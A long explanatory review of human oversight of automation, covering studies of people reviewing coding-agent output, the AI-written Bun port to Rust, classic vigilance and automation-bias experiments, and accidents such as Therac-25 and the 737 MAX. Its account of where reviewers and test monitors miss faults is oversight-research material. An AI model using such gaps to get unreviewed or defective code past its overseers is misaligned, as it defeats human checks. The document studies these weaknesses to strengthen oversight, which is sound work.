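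### When an AI system writes the code

A *coding agent* is an AI system that edits a program's files, runs the program and tries again until it marks the job as finished. A person asks for a change and reviews the result. If Naur was right that people build their theory of a program by working on it, a person who has an agent write the code may never form one.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to each build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe in which players place two symbols a turn on a five-by-five board. The researchers randomly gave some students an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory, and had 20 minutes to add features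 with only the chatbot to help.

The students with the agent finished the website faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on comprehension, which is a large gap for an experiment of this kind. Their better start gave them little advantage when they had to extend the code. Among students whose first websites were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse at the extension. This comparison is only suggestive, because the agent itself affected how accurate the first websites were. The experiment also used an older model, GPT-4.1, and students who would never have to maintain the site. Still, it shows that people can complete a program without understanding it well, even when they have all of its code in front of them.

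Overseers may not notice a fault even when they can inspect the code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks would not catch. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants could read the code, test it and question the agent before they handed the code over. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

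In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Testing a charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 would reveal the fault, because the program would give a balance of 50 instead of 0. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal it, nor would testing a cancelled charge. To catch the fault, a person had to suspect that the program might mishandle refunds, choose a test that would show this and understand the result.

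Participants often looked at a program and ran it without checking it in a way that could expose the defect. They went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those they only repeated an example or asked the agent in general terms to check its work. They produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases and failed to recognise it in five of those.

Participants were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

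A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

The researchers planted the defects, so the 39% does not measure how often real agents make such mistakes. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refund task, and a different set of defects would have given a different average. Some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher.

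### Human review in software companies

Software teams usually propose changes to a program as *pull requests*, which a colleague can read before the changes go in. This review is often the only time anyone but the author inspects the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests completed per engineer.

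The company roughly reached its target after ten months, when it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. By then the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

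After these changes, the share of pull requests that undid earlier code declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on defects, outages or how hard the code had become to maintain. The decline in reversals may also mean that fewer faults were found, because fewer people were looking for them.

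The volume of pull requests explains the fall in human review better than any special trust in AI. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-authored pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces, but the gap disappeared once the figures were weighted by contributor. For contributors with signs of heavy automation, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI cannot account for the whole difference.

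*On Autopilot?* (2026) covers AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects. Developers with little ownership of the code got their changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Most of the AI-assisted pull requests closed without any explicit review. If Naur was right, familiarity with the code should matter too, and a stranger's changes should get more scrutiny than a regular contributor's.

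*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gives some idea of what developers do instead of reading code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025. Many put their effort into writing instructions and agreeing a plan with the agent before it started, and they rarely watched it work. Afterwards, some treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said that the lines "looked legit".

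Another developer read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. So full inspection is possible, at least for the small tasks these developers tended to delegate, but it takes up much of the time that the agent saves. Each time the agent revises its work, a careful reviewer has to read it again in case something else has changed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the developers' habits may not be typical. But people outside Microsoft also worry about losing track. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of the code.

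### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner began writing it in the programming language Zig in 2021, and in 2026 he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate it into another language, Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral judge of the result.

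The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig before the rewrite. Working in groups, 64 agents translated the code in about two days, with two AI reviews of each set of changes. The result did not compile at first, and Claude took about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 errors. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, an article reposted on a discussion forum, the whole job took 11 days, cost about $165,000 and produced more than a million lines of Rust.

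Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, offer a reading rate to set against this. They studied programmers reviewing their own exercise programs, and found that a rate of 200 lines an hour or less was effective, in that it caught more than half of the defects in the code. At 200 lines an hour:

*535,496 lines ÷ 200 lines an hour ≈ 2,677 hours*

That is about 67 working weeks for one person. About 30 people would have had to read for eight hours every day to finish within the 11 days. At 300 lines an hour, the reading would still take about 1,785 hours. Both figures are too low for a review of the port, because people now run the Rust version. A million lines of Rust would take 5,000 hours at the slower rate, and the readers might still miss nearly half of the defects.

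One could argue that nobody needs to read all of a system's code, since people trust the machine code that compilers produce even though hardly anyone reads it. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) trace this back to FORTRAN, the 1950s language that spared programmers much of the work of writing machine code by hand. As checking every instruction became impractical, engineers came to rely on standard test programs, comparisons between compilers and, eventually, formal verification.

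The reply is stronger for Bun than for most AI-written software. An agent building something new has to guess what a vague request means, but Bun's Zig version already defined what the program should do. Engineers can give both versions the same input and investigate any difference. Bun's tests are mostly in JavaScript and TypeScript, so they can also run on either version. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors, except where the code explicitly opts out of those checks. By July 2026, Willison (2026) had found traces of the Rust version inside Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. Heavy use exposes many faults, though only after release.

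However, a compiler can confirm only that code obeys the language's rules, and a test covers only the cases somebody thought to include. The refund program passed its checks and was still wrong. Ferris and Bonilla also describe how checks can fail. They studied a healthcare company's software, which coding agents had written for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. She could not review the code, so she relied on tests, monitoring programs and other agents. She did not trust a test just because it passed, and had failures deliberately recreated to see whether the tests caught them.

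Even so, some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if 20 of 100 checks never ran and the other 80 passed, it would show 100%. In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the company's operations. This single case gives no rate for such failures, but it shows that people who stop reading the code still have to inspect the tests.

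Tests also help less with correcting code than with inspecting it. A failed test can show that something is wrong with Bun, but a person or another agent still has to find the cause among a million lines and fix it without breaking anything else. Sumner may be better placed to do this than most newcomers, since he built the original and much of his understanding of it should carry over if the translation kept its structure. His team could also roll back to the Zig version, though this will become less useful as they add features that exist only in Rust.

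## Experiments on people who monitor automation and take over from it

A programmer reviewing code can usually stop the program and take hours to work out what is wrong, but the operator of a chemical plant or an aircraft has to do so while it keeps running, and may have only minutes or seconds to take over. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, mostly with simple tasks that let them count what people missed.

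### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the best-known account of the problem, reports no experiment of its own. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, including watching the automation and taking over when it fails. She argued that only someone who is already controlling the process can do this job. Other scholars had cited her paper 1,800 times by November 2016, according to a tribute by Strauch that reuses the title *Ironies of Automation*.

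Bainbridge made four claims that bear on whether people can inspect and override a running system. One is that skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a novice again, and he will have to take over when the process is already going wrong. He may then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

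She also claimed that a person monitoring an automated process lacks a current picture of it. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system immediately doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

She claimed that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

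Designers often choose a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She was writing about fixed-code systems, so her conclusion directly contradicts the common reassurance that people can inspect such systems.

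Her remedy was that when people must check a computer's decisions, it should make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. A plant controller might apply five written rules once a minute and display the rule it has just used, instead of combining forty readings ten times a second. An operator who disagreed with it could then trace its decisions back to the first one they would have made differently. The plant would probably run a little less well the rest of the time.

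The claim about speed is mostly a deduction, like Wiener's argument about time. Bainbridge cites one study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Her source was a conference talk, so this is weak evidence. Researchers have tested the other three claims much more thoroughly.

### Watching for rare events

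Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from Norman Mackworth, a psychologist whom the Royal Air Force asked to find out how long radar operators could keep a good watch. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test that Mackworth designed in the 1940s. A pointer moved around a blank white dial, one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip.

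People missed more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the one- or two-hour session. Those who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely. Mackworth told some participants that the display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, where they should expect more signals, but this made no difference. A telephone message urging people to try harder sharply improved their performance, although waiting for the call had made it worse.

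Accuracy was only about 10% lower after the first half hour and fell more gradually for the rest of a two-hour session, though Shalev calls the decline drastic. Bainbridge's claim that it is "impossible" to keep an effective watch beyond half an hour is therefore too strong. How much the decline matters depends on the job. A quality inspector who misses a few more scratched bottles late in the shift does little harm, but a plant operator may have only one failure to catch in a year.

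This effect also appears in tasks less dull than Mackworth's. Drivers' ability to spot hazards declined over a 40-minute simulated trip in a partially automated car, and was worse when the researchers made the monitoring more demanding. Watching for something that rarely happens seems to be tiring, even though the person appears to be doing nothing.

Giving operators a task does not necessarily help them monitor automation. Bainbridge mentions the old practice of having operators write down instrument readings at intervals, and notes that people can do this without noticing what the numbers are.

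### Automation complacency

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. The classic experiment, reported by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested whether a machine's steady performance makes people stop checking it. It gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three tasks. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in two tanks by hand, while an automatic system watched four gauges for malfunctions and corrected those it detected. When the system missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

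Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants the automation always caught 14 of them, and for others it always caught 9. For the rest it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. The researchers told all participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

The participants whose automation alternated were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those with constant automation caught far fewer, and the gap grew over the two hours of testing. Both groups had detected malfunctions equally well when they did the whole job by hand, so differing ability didn't explain the gap. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The group with constant automation improved but still did worse than the other group.

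How reliable the constant automation was made no significant difference to how well people monitored it. People whose system missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes watched it badly, even though they had plenty of evidence that it needed watching. Poor monitoring is much easier to defend in the people whose system caught 14 of 16 malfunctions, because they had two other tasks to do and it made sense to focus on those.

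The effect appeared only when people had other work to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. A 1989 experiment with a simulated air traffic control display also did not find the expected harm. People helped by a computer were no less alert, and no worse at spotting conflicts it had missed, than people working without one.

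Session length may explain why these results differ from Mackworth's, whose participants also had nothing else to do. Parasuraman's sessions lasted only 30 minutes, and most of the decline Mackworth found appeared after that. If an employer gives a monitor other duties, the monitor may neglect the automation, but a monitor without them is likely to tire of watching it.

### Automation bias

People can also follow an automated recommendation despite correct evidence against it in front of them, which is called *automation bias*. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who did a simulated flight task with an automated aid to students who did it without one. The aid alerted users to events that needed a response. The researchers said it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that the instruments on the screen were always correct.

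People using the aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to announce, while people without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong, its users followed the recommendation about two thirds of the time, although they had all the information they needed to check it and could ignore it without anyone's permission.

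Experienced people catch more of an automated system's mistakes, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, each shown with what they believed was an AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group classified about 80% of the images correctly and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20% and 46%. Some of the images with wrong suggestions were probably harder to classify, but that could hardly explain so large a fall.

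Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, gives a plausible explanation. People tend to start from the system's recommendation and then look for information that confirms or contradicts it, so their judgement is no longer an independent check. A hospital that counts a radiologist and an AI tool as two separate readers may therefore overestimate how many errors they will catch. If each missed 10% of tumours independently, the pair would miss only 1%, but if the radiologist always agreed with the tool, the pair would miss 10%.

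### Taking over without a current picture

Bainbridge's claim about the missing picture later became part of the *out-of-the-loop problem*, researchers' term for the loss of skill and awareness in people who watch automation instead of doing the task. Strauch describes an early experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automatic controller. Similarly, a driver can feel a loose wheel, while a passenger has to see the car drift.

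Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tried to distinguish poor awareness of the situation from simple inattention. They gave people navigation decisions to make with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. Depending on the condition, participants decided alone, received advice, approved the program's choice, could veto it, or left everything to it. When the program failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide on their own. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working things out to passively receiving the result.

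This suggested that designers should automate only part of a job, but it matters which part. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which people and a computer divided a changing control task in different ways. In normal conditions, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but this also made it harder for them to recover when the automation failed.

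Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when automation chose or carried out actions as well as gathering and analysing information. So a display that highlights an unusual pressure reading should leave the operator better prepared for a failure than a system that adjusts the valve.

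The trade-off is nicknamed the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. Endsley goes further, arguing that the more reliable automation becomes, and the more of the job it does, the less likely its overseers are to have critical information and be able to take over. If she is right, improving a system makes each remaining failure harder to handle. The improvement may still be worthwhile, since a system that fails a tenth as often could cause less harm overall.

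The best measurements of how quickly people take over come from studies of automated driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 129 of these studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to intervene after a warning or a critical event. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels about 80 metres in that time. The averages from individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and less time if the situation was urgent.

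Many drivers need longer than the average of 2.7 seconds to take over, and a safe system has to allow for them. The measurement also usually ends when the driver brakes or steers, which doesn't show that the driver has understood what is happening. A driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds may still swerve into the next lane because he hasn't had time to look there.

People are also bad at judging how much they have missed. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between people's actual awareness of a situation and their own estimate of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% said the car's Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% said they had become more complacent. The same driver could experience both at different times, because the system frees people to look around but also lets their minds wander. A driver who doesn't notice that his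 awareness is low has no reason to pay more attention, and the programmers who were confident in defective code had a similar problem.

### Which skills fade

Pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's claim about skills, since most learned to fly by hand and then spent years supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues had airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The study had 16 pilots and three conditions, according to the Flight Safety Foundation: automation on, manual control, and manual control with only basic instrument data. The researchers recorded significant deviations from the correct speed, altitude or course.

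The pilots' manual skills had held up better than Bainbridge's argument would suggest. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that their manual control and instrument scanning remained strong, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Research from the 1970s found much the same pattern in pilots after breaks from flying.

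This is especially bad for oversight, because a pilot who has lost track of where the aircraft is will be less able to decide whether to override the automation, even if they can still fly level by hand. The study had only 16 pilots, too few to show how common the problem is. It also provides little evidence about people who never learned to do the job by hand. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The students who built a website with a coding agent and then understood it poorly may be an early example.

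Recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. They compared only examinations done without the tool, in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

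If the tool caused that decline, doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate within months, in a skill they had practised for years. The study wasn't randomised, so it can't establish the cause. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. The result also covers only examinations without AI, so it doesn't show that patients did worse overall, but it matters to anyone who expects the doctor to catch what the tool misses.

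### Trained crews and human variability

Most of these experiments used short tasks and people with little training. Parasuraman's participants practiced for ten minutes, worked alone and faced no consequences for mistakes. A plant crew has years of experience, written procedures, several people in the room and a strong interest in avoiding an accident.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) argue that these differences matter. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. This is the most serious challenge to the laboratory results. Such studies can include only a limited number of crews, so they might miss a moderate effect. But the laboratory pattern was supposed to guide the design of control rooms like this one, and designers can't assume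 that it applies there.

Laboratory tasks can still show that a mechanism exists. Parasuraman's experiment changed the automation's reliability and kept almost everything else the same, so it established that constant reliability can reduce monitoring, but not how much less a nuclear crew will monitor. Training and real stakes should make crews more careful, which would make the effect smaller. But it could also be larger, because the automation in the experiment failed at least twice every ten minutes, and a crew whose automation fails once in ten years has had far more time to stop expecting a failure.

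Accident records don't show how reliably pilots correct automation either. Endsley cites a review that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding or working with the automation. But nobody keeps a comparable count of the flights on which a pilot noticed a fault, switched the automation off and landed without incident.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) focus on those uncounted successes in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They object to their field's habit of treating people as unreliable machine parts whose variability engineers should remove. In their view, imperfect systems work because people can adapt what they do to conditions that designers never know exactly in advance. They give the example of anaesthetists who received a new patient monitor that didn't suit heart operations. The staff worked out an elaborate way to reconfigure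 the screen before each operation, and came to call the result the "normal" screen.

Hollnagel and Dekker's criticism of a literature that mostly counts errors is fair, because experiments with one right answer per trial leave participants little room to show ingenuity. But they give examples without measuring how often improvisation helps or harms, and the anaesthetists could prepare before the patient arrived. Hollnagel and Dekker also accept that people need to know what they are dealing with. They say the crews of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had little chance, because nobody had told them about the software that was pushing the nose down.

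Bainbridge is closer to them than the usual summary of her paper suggests. She blamed designers for leaving operators with an arbitrary set of tasks and little support, and ended by saying that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have enough time.

### Remedies

People are poor at watching for rare events, but alarms help them respond faster. In the driving studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers took over faster after a sound or a vibration than after a visual warning alone or no warning. But when faults are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of normal hours. Over 10,000 hours, it will sound about 100 times when there is no fault and about once for a real one. Operators who learn this will tend to ignore the alarm or switch it off. Someone also has to notice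 when the alarm itself has failed, so the operator still has to do the monitoring that the alarm was meant to take over.

A controller can also mask a slow leak by pumping harder, much as Ashby's air conditioning masked the outside heat. Bainbridge recommended that the system also monitor its own controls for unusual movements, and that automatic systems fail obviously.

Practice helps with the failures that trainers can foresee. Drivers who had already taken over once in an experiment did so faster the next time. Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impossible. She mentions a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was present, which may have kept them in practice. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she also advised teaching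 general strategies for solving problems. The pilots' results suggest that practice should include navigation and diagnosis as well as handling the controls. Operators of very reliable systems need the most practice, even though it seems least necessary for them, because they get almost no experience from their ordinary work.

*Adaptive automation* shifts a task between the person and the machine as conditions change. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults do one of three tasks by hand for ten minutes, leave it to the automation for ten, and then take it back. People generally did better on the other two tasks while the third was automated, and they showed no lasting loss when they took it back. But the benefit shrank with practice, and ten minutes of automation is too short to show much about skills that fade over months.

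In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether handing a task back to people would reduce complacency. People who had temporarily taken over the monitoring task by hand were better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards. This looks like a simple remedy for some jobs, but it is harder to use where the machine does something no person can do, because the task can't be handed back.

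Automation that was less reliable at times also kept people alert, but few managers would buy an unreliable system for that reason. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer.

Her own remedy is a computer that decides in a way its operator can follow. This suits fixed-code systems better than learned models, which have no written rules to display. Endsley adds that some learned models change as they keep learning. A user may spend months learning where a tool fails, and an update may then make that knowledge wrong.

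Some failures develop within a few seconds, which is too fast for any of these remedies. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would work for them. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

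## Accident investigations of Therac-25, the 737 MAX, Knight Capital and The DAO

Accident investigations show how people cope with automation when a patient, an aircraft or a company is at stake. Four well-documented cases involve the Therac-25 radiation machine, the 737 MAX airliner, Knight Capital's share-trading program and The DAO, an investment fund that consisted only of code. All four systems ran fixed code, and the computers followed it throughout.

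### Therac-25 and a fault that depended on fast typing

The Therac-25, which Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold from 1982, treated cancer with radiation. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak electron beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam about 100 times stronger hit a metal target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the stronger beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would get a massive overdose.

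An earlier model, the Therac-20, had interlocks, physical devices that keep the beam off unless the equipment is in place. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, found that AECL had ignored programming errors in its safety analysis and had put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion without justifying the figure. Only eleven Therac-25s went into service, and they gave six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

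The best-understood Therac-25 overdoses happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. The program ran several tasks at once, including one that read the prescription and set up the beam and another that moved the turntable. After the operator filled in the screen, the first task spent about eight seconds setting magnets. It should have checked for changes to the prescription throughout, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first magnet.

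If an operator typed X for X-ray by mistake and corrected it to E for electron within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to its electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and the program apparently never checked that the beam and the turntable matched. This race condition was most likely to affect operators who had become quick at their job.

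On 21 March an experienced operator made this correction. The prescription was for 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The manual did not explain the number. A sheet attached to the machine described it as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified meant that the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, which suggested that the dose was too low. The dose had probably exceeded what the instruments could measure.

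At Tyler, the patient was getting up to find help when the operator pressed P, for "proceed", and the Therac-25 fired again. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The program classed the fault as a minor pause, and operators could resume treatment after such a pause by pressing P, up to five times. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. One operator involved in an overdose testified that her training had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Her trust resembles the complacency in Parasuraman's experiments, but the operator at Tyler also saw false information on the display.

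The first dose was over before anyone could react. The Therac-25 stopped itself, and the operator restarted it. After an earlier overdose, Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL to make the machine require a full reset for such faults. AECL only cut the number of restarts allowed from five to three.

AECL engineers tested the machine in Tyler for a day without reproducing the fault. One reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The clinic started using it again, and on 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later. The first patient died five months after his treatment.

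The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the fault appeared only when they edited the prescription quickly, and Hager had to practise before he could produce it at will. Leveson and Turner write that an AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the error, and succeeded only after Hager explained how fast he had to type. Hager had found a trigger that AECL had missed, and he had done so without seeing the code. When users later asked for the source code, AECL refused to provide it.

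AECL had also made an earlier repair that missed the cause. In July 1985 a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads while the console displayed "no dose" and the operator pressed P four times. AECL could not reproduce that fault either. Its engineers suspected a small switch that signaled the turntable's position to the computer, so they redesigned the switch system. The company then told hospitals that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, although it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause.

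This claim made later faults harder to find. In December 1985, three months after AECL had modified the machine at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, a patient there developed a striped burn. The staff investigated several explanations, including her heating pad. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the new safety devices and AECL's figure had kept them from suspecting an overdose. When the hospital asked AECL, the company replied that the machine could not have caused the damage.

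A second overdose at Yakima, in January 1987, exposed a different programming error, which may also explain the Hamilton accident. Before each treatment, the program ran a set-up routine hundreds of times. It checked the turntable only if a number in memory was not zero. The programmer had the routine add 1 to this number on every pass, but could have set it to 1 instead. The number occupied one byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to 0 and the program skipped the check.

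An operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He already had terminal cancer and died in April from complications related to the overdose. AECL fixed the error by setting the number to a constant value.

Both errors were easy to fix once AECL understood them, but making the whole machine safe took much longer. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986. AECL sent its first correction plan in June and revised it five times over the next 13 months. Meanwhile, clinics kept treating patients, under instructions to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open. An AECL manager later said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the second Yakima overdose, but nobody had installed them there yet. Clinics were first advised to stop routine treatment in February 1987, and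 the restriction lasted until August, 26 months after the first overdose.

The Therac-20's software had the same error in handling edits as the Therac-25 at Tyler. At the University of Chicago, the Therac-20's fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week when new students began using it, then stopped tripping for months. A physicist there, Frank Borger, traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the prescription. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the error injured nobody.

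This comparison supports Bainbridge's case for automatic responses to very fast failures. AECL eventually added a circuit to the Therac-25 that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. It also added an independent check on the turntable, which a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended in September 1985.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The Therac-25 was unusual because its accidents came from coding errors. Leveson and Turner observe that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the software's requirements, such as omitting a situation the software must handle. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit this description.

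The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS used a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one bad reading could activate it in normal flight.

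Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement sensor that was misaligned by about 21 degrees. MCAS responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down. Each time it activated, it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a little under ten seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch. If MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and a pilot moved it back by only 2, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of position after five rounds.

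The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller, and the aircraft dived into the sea. According to Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), the plane crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people.

The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two cut-out switches that disconnected power from the stabiliser's motor. The checklist for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving when it shouldn't, told pilots to use these switches. But the crew first had to recognise the problem while the control column was vibrating to warn of a stall and the displays disagreed about speed and altitude. It was also harder to recognise because MCAS stopped and restarted, and pilots expected a runaway stabiliser to move continuously.

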